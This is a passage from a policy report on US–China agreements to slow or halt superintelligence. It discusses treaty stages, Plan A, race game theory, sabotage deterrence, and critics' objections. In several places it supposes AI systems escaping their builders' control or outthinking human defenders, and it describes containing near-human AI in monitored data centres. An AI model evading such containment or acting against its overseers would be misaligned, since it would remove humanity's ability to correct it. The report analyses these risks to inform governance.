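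Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to accept all of this at once, so they sketch a possible six-stage path. In the first stage, the United States and China would rule out certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In the second, they would open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before large training runs. They would then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them, and the treaty would take effect only in the fourth stage. The last two stages would be for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence. The incident channel of September 2026 resembles part of the second stage, but neither country has publicly promised to announce its training runs.

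Scher and colleagues believed in 2025 that the treaty would be technically sufficient if states adopted it immediately, but they warned that progress in AI could undermine it. Their assumption that monitors could worry less about the running of existing models already looks weaker. They made it because those models did not seem able to advance AI research much in August 2025. Less than a year later, according to *Pacing the Frontier*, the leading companies believed they could be close to automating that research. A treaty signed now would probably have to restrict what existing models may work on, which would require more intrusive monitoring.

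### Plan A, a slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, proposes a slowdown rather than a halt. In its detailed scenario *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China reach a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group recommends this course, which it calls Plan A, but does not predict it. According to the group's launch post, without the deal superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in this scenario.

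In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, a blogger who contributed to the plan, says the two governments would first take joint control of new chips. The few companies that design and make them could ship only to licensed customers, and auditors from both countries would watch the factories. Investigators would then trace existing chips through customer records and look for large data centres. The post estimates that they would find 98.5 per cent of these chips. Owners would move them to licensed data centres that the other country could inspect, using monitoring technology that would take one or two years to develop.

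The missing 1.5 per cent could still be a lot of hardware. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the world probably had more than 12 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, and 1.5 per cent of that would be over 180,000. If one organisation could gather them all in secret, it could repeat the Grok 4 training run in under three months. The authors calculate that a covert project with the hidden share would still need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

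Plan A would also make all AI research public. Governments and outside researchers could then see what each developer was doing. Dozens of companies around the world could also catch up with the leading developers, so that no small group controlled the best systems. MIRI's treaty, by contrast, would make it a crime to publish some of this research.

From the early 2030s, the two governments would set a ceiling on model capabilities and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they would hold it at roughly the level of the most brilliant humans. Developers would keep these systems in sealed data centres, monitored by people and other companies' AI systems. They would use them to work out how to make superintelligence safe. Around 2040, once they were confident of the results, governments would give trustworthy AI systems the final say over dangerous powers such as nuclear weapons, and superintelligence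 would follow. Until then, both sides would deliberately leave their data centres exposed, so that if one side cheated, the other could destroy its data centres.

Alexander gives several reasons for not waiting longer. Arms control agreements often collapse, and hidden chips become more dangerous with time. Cheaper hardware and better algorithms might eventually let people train a dangerous model on equipment that nobody could track. Delay would also prolong the risk from pandemics, nuclear war and other threats that AI might help prevent.

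He expects double-digit and even triple-digit annual economic growth under the plan, which would make a slowdown much easier for governments to accept than a halt. Triple-digit growth would mean the economy at least doubling every year, which no large economy has done, so the upper end of the forecast is very uncertain. The plan also works only if developers can safely contain AI as capable as the best human researchers. Scher and colleagues think early systems of this kind may be neither trustworthy nor controllable, and would not rely on them to solve the safety problem.

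### Criticisms of Plan A

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that the plan lacks a proper way to make decisions. In the scenario, the leaders bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to ban a risky training practice if the United States does the same. More generally, countries ban a practice everywhere once a majority of them, weighted by "bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. The critique objects that openness would then merely give powerful states better information for applying pressure. It also anticipates the reply that the plan was only meant to provide a channel for this kind of bargaining.

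That reply would be fair up to a point, since MIRI's council would also depend on bargaining between Washington and Beijing. The designs differ more in what happens when the bargaining fails. MIRI's treaty keeps existing limits in force until both countries agree to change them, whereas Plan A apparently leaves a new training practice legal until enough powerful states object, and by then a company may already have used it.

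Other critics think Plan A does too little about more efficient algorithms. One commenter on AI Futures Project's launch post argued that researchers who could communicate freely would probably discover and publish a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make control of data centres useless. The commenter wanted to confine advanced knowledge to researchers with security clearances and to punish anyone who spread it.

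One reply called this criticism overstated, because Plan A includes significant efforts to slow algorithmic progress. One author added that restrictions on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, but was open to them if they gained political support and someone found a way to limit the harm. Another participant saw a problem with secrecy itself. If American and Chinese officials were stationed in each other's laboratories, both governments would learn of an efficient algorithm, and either could use it without the other knowing.

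The objection still has some force, because progress under Plan A would come mostly from adding chips. If someone found a much better algorithm in the 2030s, there would be far more hardware to run it on. One participant preferred to restrict the chip supply heavily and let algorithms improve, which they thought might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios.

### A joint international project

A joint project would end competition between states at the frontier. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only institution allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a ban on development by anyone else. The idea resembles the Baruch Plan of 1946, under which an international authority would have owned the most dangerous nuclear activities.

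Members of a globally monitored project would have less reason to fear that a rival was about to win, but they would have to agree on where to build the system and who would control it. They would also need everything a halt requires to stop work elsewhere. Scher and colleagues therefore think such a project might come at the end of a halt, once safety research had a long record of success.

### How other countries would join

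The United States and China could not rely on a deal that left everyone else free to keep developing advanced AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries would probably gain a couple of years before developers elsewhere caught up.

Both designs use rewards and pressure to win other states' cooperation. Under MIRI's treaty, members could own and buy AI chips under supervision, while non-members would lose access to chips and chipmaking equipment and might face sanctions. Under Plan A, other countries would follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. Alexander describes these countries as observers who would not really have a vote. That would be awkward for China, whose official documents say all countries should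 have an equal right to develop AI.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks the plan treats host countries as convenient pieces of land. His example is a proposal to put Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the rival could reach them. The host governments might well refuse, and Friedman warns that these sites could tempt a nervous state to strike first.

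Middle powers are countries with wealth, technical skill or a place in the chip supply chain but no leading frontier developer. Some have considerable leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, and South Korean companies make much of the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state and would object if it signed a treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying an existing nuclear arrangement, under which Taiwan accepts international inspections through an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency without belonging to the non-proliferation treaty.

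Middle powers could act before the United States and China agree on anything. They could declare the location and size of their own large data centres, let foreign inspectors practise on them, pay for research into monitoring, and offer asylum to whistleblowers from secret AI projects. The Netherlands and South Korea could also require buyers to accept tracking of chips or equipment, though they would risk lost sales and retaliation. Scher and colleagues include several of these measures in their proposals but expect the United States and China to lead. If middle powers went first, the two larger countries could start negotiations with inspection methods that others had already tried.

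## Why would rival states gain from restraint?

Governments limit a technology when they expect to be better off than if they kept competing. In a race for superintelligence, the winner would get most of the benefits, but if it lost control of the system it built, every country would suffer. Whether that gives rivals enough reason to hold back depends largely on how likely they think a catastrophe is. An example with invented numbers shows why.

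### Two states and one choice

Two states each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to race or restrain themselves. Mutual restraint is worth 60 to each. A state that races alone gets 100 and leaves its rival with 10. If both race, either might win, and each gets 55 on average. A catastrophe is worth −100 to both, and any race brings one with probability p, whether one state races or two. The expected value of any outcome that involves racing is:

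(1 − p) × value without a catastrophe − 100 × p

| Outcome for one state | No catastrophe | Expected value at p = 0.1 | Expected value at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| It races alone | 100 | 80 | 40 |
| Both race | 55 | 39.5 | 8.5 |
| It restrains and the rival races | 10 | −1 | −23 |

At p = 0.1, each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. A state that races gets 80 instead of 60 if the rival holds back, and 39.5 instead of −1 if the rival races. Both states therefore race and get 39.5 each, although each would get 60 if both held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

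At p = 0.3, a state whose rival shows restraint earns 60 by doing the same and 40 by racing. If the rival races, the state earns 8.5 by racing too and −23 by restraint. Each state therefore does best by matching the other, and both prefer mutual restraint, which makes this a trust dilemma. The trust dilemma begins when p rises above 0.2, the point at which racing alone is worth 60, the same as mutual restraint.

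What an agreement needs therefore depends on how large governments believe the risk, p, to be. If they put it below 0.2, a government would cheat even if it fully trusted its rival, so the agreement needs penalties large enough to cancel the gain from cheating. Above 0.2, the obstacle is fear of being cheated, and each side mostly needs evidence that the other is holding back. At p = 0.3, a state gains from restraint if it thinks its rival is more than 61 per cent likely to hold back. At p = 0.5, that threshold falls to 27 per cent.

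The two governments may estimate p differently. If one believes it is 0.1 and the other 0.3, the first will race regardless, and the second, knowing this, will race too, so the less worried government decides the outcome. If Trump meant it when he called catastrophe warnings a "sick conspiracy", Washington's estimate would be well below the level at which a government prefers mutual restraint to racing. The Qiushi essay suggests that at least some people in Beijing are above that level.

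### How much fear would be enough?

Researchers at RAND, a US policy institute, found the same switch in a more general model. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries choose between a normal and an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking in most economic and military work. The first to reach it gets A and the other gets B. If either accelerates, both bear a shared cost c. A country on the normal path still has a chance x of beating an accelerating rival. Mutual restraint is stable only if:

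c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

If A is 100, B is 10 and the slower country wins one time in five, the shared cost must exceed 27. Diplomats could lower that threshold by promising the loser a larger share of the benefits, which raises B. The model assumes that the two countries are identical and hold the same beliefs, and that exactly one of them will build AGI.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a version in which the countries choose again each year, and if one cheats, the other responds by accelerating permanently. Cooperation is easier to sustain while AGI seems distant, because both sides have more years of benefits to lose. But when AGI is furthest away, their result requires ordinary AI to yield more if both countries go slowly than if both hurry. That is doubtful, since hurrying produces better models, which bring in more revenue.

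Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask how bad a catastrophe would have to be to change states' behaviour. They assume that racing carries a 15 per cent risk and measure the harm, C, against the value of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all race, their formulas give these results:

| Harm from catastrophe, relative to a safe win | Best policy |
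|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| About 1.6 to 8.9 | Do what the rival does |
| Above about 8.9 | Pause, even if the rival races |

If luck plays a larger part in who wins, the two thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2. Someone who thinks human extinction is many times as bad as winning is good should therefore favour stopping even if the rival does not. The worked example rules this out only because the risk in it is the same with one racer as with two. If a second racer raised the risk from 0.3 to more than about 0.5, a state would do best to hold back even if its rival raced.

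The state that is behind is harder to persuade. If the leader would win an even contest 73 per cent of the time, the same formulas imply that it would join a mutual pause once C reached 0.4, while the laggard would hold out until C reached 2.8. *Safety Not Guaranteed* reports a related pattern: a laggard waits if it is weak or the rivalry is moderate, so the danger comes from a laggard that is both capable and hostile. *The IAEA Solution* sets out one remedy, a bargain in which the laggard gives up one dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries with it. Washington's chip controls instead restrict a rival's access to technology.

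In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses can still build superintelligence first, and does so without risk. The word "pause" is therefore misleading, because it refers to a slow, careful project rather than a halt to all development. They also argue that governments increasingly fear loss of control, but most of their evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, before political support for AI safety weakened.

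*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a much bleaker conclusion because it assumes leaders want something different. In its model, a state's security equals its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. The model leaves out catastrophe, so a state that slows down alone always loses, and a prisoner's dilemma follows. The paper justifies this on the grounds that defeat by a rival is an immediate danger, while loss of control is a future one. Many leaders probably think this way. If so, their beliefs are the obstacle to agreement, and new evidence could change them.

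### Cutting corners, and what rivals know about each other

Developers can also race to different degrees, by taking more or less care. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) model several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A working AI is worth 1 to its builder, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 − e, where e measures enmity between teams, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

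If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses:

s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

"Racing to the Precipice" models a race to build advanced AI in which rivals can improve their chances of winning by skimping on safety. When skill and skimping matter equally, and no one knows how capable any competitor is, two bitter rivals run a 50 per cent risk of disaster and five run an 80 per cent risk. If two rivals are only half as hostile, the risk falls to zero.

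More surprisingly, knowledge can make the race more dangerous. For two teams at maximum enmity, the formulas give these risks of disaster:

| µ (how much capability matters) | Teams know nothing | Each knows its own capability | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

"Racing to the Precipice" models teams competing to build advanced AI first. When each team knows only its own capability, a weak team takes more safety risks to catch up. When every team's capability is public, the leader takes more risks if the runner-up is close. The leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, a measure of how much a team minds a rival winning, so a longer lead makes it more careful.

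That last result supports one argument for racing. In 2024 the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner urged the United States to get far enough ahead that it could use part of its lead to work on safety. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that he assumed China would not attack first and that Washington would choose to use its lead this way. They see little sign that the Trump administration would make that choice.

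Armstrong and colleagues also assume that losing to a rival is never worse than a disaster, that the fastest team always wins, and that a team can make its AI completely safe by accepting delay. Scher and colleagues, who drafted the treaty for a halt, would reject the last assumption.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of this set-up but add luck. A state's chance of winning depends on its lead, after subtracting what it spends on safety, and on how decisive the race is, written m:

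chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead))

Here e is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. A higher m makes a lead more decisive. A lead of 0.1 wins 62 per cent of the time when m is 5 and 88 per cent when m is 20. In most cases, a more decisive race is more dangerous, because cutting a few corners then raises the chance of winning much more.

Luck also affects whether it is safer for rival states to know each other's capabilities. When the race is not very decisive, this knowledge makes it safer, because a state that sees it is far behind has little reason to gamble. But in a highly decisive race it adds danger, because two states that find they are level both drop their precautions. In one simulation, the switch comes at about m = 6, where m measures how decisive the race is.

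Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with Cold War history. In 1957 the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 to the Soviet Union's four, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. Honest disclosure might have prevented this buildup. By contrast, the launch of the first Soviet satellite revealed a close contest and set off the space race. These cases were chosen to illustrate the model and do not test it. The model also leaves out bluffing, which was central to the missile race. Khrushchev had boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages".

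Telling a rival how capable one's models are may reassure it now, but could become dangerous later if the race for superintelligence becomes more decisive as it nears the end. The exchange of test methods that Bessent proposed could have the same effect if it showed each side how close the other was to superintelligence. States can more safely share evidence that they are obeying a limit than evidence of what their best models can do.

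The players in these models are calculating, but real people also act out of fear of losing. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of volunteers repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Early habits, reactions to the opponent and fear of falling behind led to unsafe choices, even among people who were not seeking risk. Volunteers in a game are a poor guide to how governments behave, but the result suggests that an early unsafe choice could be hard to reverse.

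### The Manhattan Trap

In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended developing AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the usual reasons for such a project are also reasons against it. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument and identifies three dangers that follow from them.

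A race to build advanced AI could start a war. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent to a US project would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. It would hold back only if it didn't understand the danger, didn't know about the project, or thought it could win the race. The case for racing assumes that rivals understand the danger, and the project is unlikely to stay secret because it would need huge data centres. If the rival thought it could win, the race would be close and the United States might lose.

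The winner of a race to build advanced AI could also lose control of it. An AI able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the state that built it. The AI would give that state a decisive advantage only if its abilities grew too fast for rivals to catch up, and such rapid growth would leave less time to make it safe.

Finally, the few people in charge of the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country's courts, legislature and voters, and could use it to end democracy there even if the project was meant to defend it.

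Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma. They illustrate it with payoffs of 10 for mutual restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for being left behind. With those numbers, restraint is the better choice for any state that sees more than an 11 per cent chance that its rival will also restrain itself. They infer that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. They are right in principle, but how imperfect it can be depends entirely on the payoffs. The earlier example, at p = 0.3, required a 61 per cent chance.

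They also describe a case in which racing is rational despite the danger. Suppose Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if Washington holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it will build. An agreement would change that decision only if it cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

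The argument does not apply to everyone. A government that expects AI to spread gradually through the economy has less reason to start a crash programme but still has ordinary reasons to compete. A ruler who expected to control the system might regard the concentration of power as a benefit. Katzke and Futerman think inspectors could easily tell a superintelligence project from civilian AI, although they accept that distributed training or better algorithms could change this. Both already use the same kinds of chips, which blurs the distinction.

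In a trust dilemma, a mistaken belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, because they see neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who considers the story of a Chinese race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". However, in 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. American opponents of a halt cited the plan as a reason not to stop, although it was a company's plan and not a state programme.

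### Deterrence by sabotage

Rivals might restrain each other without signing an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that a state would sabotage any rival's AI project that seemed likely to give the rival dominance, because the state would be in danger whether the rival kept control of the AI or lost it. Knowing this, no state would try to gain dominance that way. The paper calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could escalate from secret interference in a training run to missile strikes on data centres.

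The threat of sabotage could deter even a government that does not fear catastrophe. In the worked example at p = 0.1, racing alone is worth 80. Suppose sabotage stops the racer before any catastrophe and leaves it with 10. If the chance of being stopped this way is above about 29 per cent, racing alone is worth less than the 60 from mutual restraint.

One difficulty is deciding what should trigger an attack. Nuclear retaliation follows an unmistakable event, but sabotage has to come before the dangerous system exists, and there is no obvious point at which ordinary AI development becomes a bid for dominance. Rivals' progress is also hard to see. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that the arrangement is stable only if each side can both observe the other's work and disrupt it. Satellites can locate data centres but can't detect improvements in algorithms, and companies keep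 some of their strongest models unreleased.

The threat could also lead to war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point out that developers may learn to protect their projects against hacking and covert sabotage. That would leave missiles as the only threat, which would be dangerously unstable. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over apparently harmless research, but they think either might take the risk if it saw a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. A threat that looks empty for years and then suddenly becomes serious is a poor deterrent, because the other side may not notice the change in time.

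Hendrycks and colleagues anticipated many of these problems. They propose that governments tell each other in advance how they would escalate, make their data centres more transparent, and build them away from cities. They present physical attack as a last resort and describe the arrangement as only "potentially stable". They also say that setting thresholds and monitoring rival projects are "wicked problems" with no purely technical solution.

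These are sensible answers, but they require much of the cooperation that MAIM was supposed to make unnecessary. Two governments that had agreed on thresholds and opened their data centres to each other would already have important parts of a treaty. Sabotage may therefore work better as a way to enforce an agreement than as a substitute for one, as in Plan A, which leaves each side's data centres exposed to the other. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MAIM already described relations between the AI powers. American companies have continued to build more capable models since then, so if such a threat exists, it has not yet deterred them.

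*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States concentrate on surviving the transition to AGI, with more resilient systems and defences against AI-enabled weapons, rather than on winning the race or slowing it. The paper does not propose this as a route to agreement, but it could help make one possible. If better defences raised the value of being left behind from 10 to 40 in the worked example, then at p = 0.3 a state would need 34 per cent confidence in its rival's restraint, instead of 61 per cent.

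## Why do governments and critics oppose an agreement?

Opponents of limits on frontier AI often disagree with each other. Some think AI will be so powerful that the United States must stay ahead of China, while others think it will not be powerful enough to justify the limits. Others fear the powers governments would need to enforce a deal, and China has its own reasons to refuse.

### The American lead and the fear of cheating

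In a policy paper of 14 May 2026, quoted in Backer (2026), Anthropic called it "essential" that the United States and its allies stay ahead of authoritarian governments such as China's. It expected that AI would soon be powerful enough to repress citizens on an unprecedented scale and alter the balance of power among nations. An agreement that held the United States and China to the same limit would let China catch up. It could also favour the side more willing to cheat. Journalists, courts or employees might well expose a secret American project, while the Chinese government could hide one more easily. If the United States alone complied, it would give up its lead without becoming any safer.

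In *America First Meets Safety First*, Brundage and Werner (2025) reply that the United States can't keep powerful AI from China indefinitely. China has the engineers and mainly lacks computing power, which it will eventually get. Ten times as many chips also give much less than ten times the performance. If so, Washington would be giving up an advantage it was going to lose anyway. Brundage and Werner want it to compete and cooperate at the same time, and to reassure Beijing that American AI is not a threat to Communist Party rule. Chinese leaders who saw it as a threat might cut corners on safety or even go to war.

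This reply is only partly convincing. Brundage and Werner wrote in April 2025 that the gap had narrowed substantially, but a year later CAISI still put China's best model about eight months behind. A temporary lead could also be decisive if the leader automated AI research first, though Katzke and Futerman's warning about losing control would then apply most strongly.

The usual answer to the fear of cheating is inspection. Plan A aims to be "trustless", meaning that neither side could break the deal even if it wanted to. No real inspection system would be that good, but a side that cheated would gain only what it could build before the other side found out and responded. The risk of cheating is therefore a very strong objection to a deal without inspections, but a much weaker one to a deal under which inspectors would find a large covert project within months.

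### Export controls as an alternative

Export controls appeal to American officials because they slow China without limiting American companies' own research or requiring Beijing's consent. Washington introduced the main controls in October 2022, restricting sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. It later closed loopholes, added more Chinese companies to its restricted list and pressed Japan and the Netherlands to take part. In April 2025 it banned sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules, but by 2026 it was licensing the more advanced H200. In November it tightened the rules again.

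By late 2026 the controls had helped preserve America's large lead in chips. Their effect on models is harder to measure, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would be without them. Brundage and Werner think the controls have slowed China's progress but also pushed companies such as DeepSeek to use their chips more efficiently. By most estimates, Chinese models have stayed within several months of the frontier, so the controls have not stopped China from building advanced AI.

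The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that US chip export controls make everyone less safe. China retaliated by restricting exports of critical minerals and rare earths, and the essay estimates that the disruption cost the chip industry hundreds of billions of dollars. It also warns that if Beijing thought American companies were about to reach AGI with chips made in Taiwan, it might act against Taiwan in ways it would not otherwise have considered. Most importantly for an agreement, the essay claims that the controls have blocked an international safety regime and will continue to do so, because no such regime can work without China.

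This claim has proved too strong, because the two governments have since agreed on an incident channel while the controls remained in force. Limits on computing power would be harder to separate from the chip trade, and China would probably ask for chips in return for accepting such limits. Washington could then use the controls in bargaining, but only if it was willing to relax them.

The controls have also created some of the procedures that an agreement would need. In January 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the Trump administration began requiring chipmakers to identify their customers and their customers' customers, check how securely buyers would store the hardware, and send chips to an independent laboratory for testing. The rules were part of a plan to sell certain chips to China. They help the US government track where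 chips go, but they don't give the Chinese government a way to check what American companies are doing.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that governments should organise policy around superintelligence. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they compare AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They argue that its effects will depend on how quickly people build products, reorganise workplaces and change laws, which usually takes much longer than inventing the technology.

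Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic loss of control a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and research could show whether it is. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers once gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. That number reflected imperfect measurements, and better ones settled whether the asteroid would hit. Narayanan and Kapoor think estimates of the risk from AI are even less reliable, because they are not based on similar past events or a precise model. They argue that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

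Narayanan and Kapoor particularly oppose nonproliferation, meaning any policy that limits how many people or countries can obtain powerful AI. They argue that knowledge of how to build it is already widespread and training keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily harsher. If a few companies supplied everyone, a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products, and only those companies' researchers would have the access needed for deep safety work. A leak or a cheaper training method could then suddenly defeat the policy, with few other defences in place.

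In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan propose resilience as the alternative, meaning the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Society survived the first computer worms without restricting access to computers. Companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at repairing it. The paper proposes similar work for hospitals, schools and power grids, and better screening of orders for synthetic DNA. These measures help whether or not an attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan consider chip controls a modest and defensible way to protect a national lead, but a poor way to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, since public models trail the most advanced ones by only a few months.

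They also point out that nuclear controls could rely on a physical bottleneck, enriched uranium, and say AI has no equivalent. This is true of finished models, which anyone can copy, but much less true of training new frontier models, which takes huge numbers of chips from very few suppliers. Their argument is therefore stronger against trying to contain existing abilities than against limiting the next generation of models.

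In July, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework was correct "unless and until" there was a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. On 10 November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* a research organisation that will test for such a discontinuity. They now describe advanced AI as transformative but still expect institutions to limit the speed of change, and say resilience "must become central". In their first tests, AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. The three accept that AI has progressed rapidly on research tasks whose results are easy to check.

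The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes several of their premises, including that adoption will be slow, that there are strict limits on how fast AI can progress, and that people can control advanced AI without first giving it the right goals. The most serious problem with resilience is that it works best when people survive a failure and learn from it. Better defences for hospitals would help against criminals using AI, but might do little against a system that could outthink the defenders.

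Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposes that the two camps agree now on warning signs, without settling who is right, and become more willing to slow AI if enough of the signs occur. Examples include unemployment above 25 per cent or an extremely severe pandemic. Sceptics could accept this because they expect the conditions never to be met. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes the idea but doubts that anyone would keep the promise, because developers have already passed many supposed red lines with little reaction. Signs as extreme as Buterin's might also come too late.

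### Surveillance and a monopoly of power

Governments would have to know where the chips are and what people do with them to enforce limits on AI. The technologist Ramez Naam, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says Plan A's proposals violate "the spirit of the 1st and 4th Amendments" to the US Constitution, which protect free speech and forbid unreasonable searches. He accepts that the plan is meant to prevent authoritarianism but calls the result "a recipe" for it.

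*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* explains the danger in more detail. Under Plan A, governments would have physical access to the data passing through AI data centres, in readable form. By then people would be using AI to run businesses, design products and plan election campaigns, so a government that misused this access could watch almost everything. The plan does include zero data retention, under which companies do not store what users write, but the guarantee covers very little. The proposed worldwide caps are:

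| Protection for users' data | Maximum computing power, in H100 equivalents |
|---|---|
| Zero retention | 100 thousand |
| Zero retention on a probabilistic basis | 100 million |
| No zero-retention guarantee | 100 billion |

If all three categories reached their caps, only about a millionth of the total would have the full guarantee. Plan A also says little about what would happen if a government stopped honouring the guarantee. Because the plan bans the training of new open-weight models, people could not switch to an advanced model on their own machines.

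In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Scott Alexander defends the chip rules by arguing that they would affect an industry but not ordinary people. He compares the licences and inspections to those that makers and sellers of addictive medicines already accept, and guesses that they would raise chip prices by a few per cent. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, since training one frontier model on consumer devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. If production of such devices roughly doubled, governments might have to tax them or require them to use chips that can't train AI.

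Alexander also argues that a race would concentrate power more than Plan A would. One company might win and take over much of the economy, or a government might seize that company. Under Plan A, open research would help rivals catch up. Plan A predicts that by 2035 about ten companies in three to six countries would each have at least a quarter of the leader's computing power. Alexander admits that the ban on new open-weight models is a real loss of freedom. He also worries that a government might adopt the parts of the plan that concentrate power and drop the parts that spread it.

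His comparison with medicines addresses the fear that inspectors would search people's homes, but not the fear about data centres. An inspector at a medicine factory does not learn what patients say or think, whereas someone with access to an AI data centre could read users' conversations. One of the plan's authors replied to the critique that Plan A would still work without the ban on open-weight models and with much stronger privacy protection. In the same discussion, one participant conceded that without the ban, terrorists would probably engineer pandemics eventually, though better defences might prevent the worst outcomes.

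Another participant objected that any plan giving governments enough power to control AI could be changed slightly to let them keep that power for themselves, and that they would usually prefer the changed version. No privacy rule can fully solve this problem. The reply was that some outcomes are still much better than others, and that a group of several governments, some of them democratic, is less dangerous than one dictator. That is reasonable, but it depends on countries other than the United States and China having real influence, which Plan A does not guarantee.

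### Lost medical and economic gains

Vice President Vance told the Paris summit that excessive restriction would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations" (Egan, Michaels and Withers, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, 2025). If advanced AI would cure diseases, more people die with every year of delay. *Import AI 473* (Clark, 2026) summarises further arguments against pacing AI development from a group of researchers who study pacing. Computing power would keep getting cheaper during a slowdown, so progress might jump when the limits ended. Governments might also find bad rules hard to reverse, as has happened with nuclear power.

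The writer Maxwell Tabarrok, also quoted by Mowshowitz, doubts that a delay would improve safety much. He asks what researchers could have learned during a pause in 2023 about how to make Anthropic's powerful 2026 model, Mythos, safe. So far, safety methods have improved alongside the models, partly because customers want products they can control. This is a good argument against stopping early, but a weaker one against Plan A, under which developers would pause only after their models had become much more capable.

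Whether a delay is worthwhile depends heavily on its length, as a hypothetical example shows. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a third of those deaths, a ten-year delay would result in 200 million more deaths, or about 2.4 per cent of the world's population. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of human extinction by more than 2.4 percentage points. A 40-year halt would have to reduce it by almost 10 points. People who also count future generations would accept a much smaller reduction. Anyone who thinks a delay would not improve safety should reject both delays.

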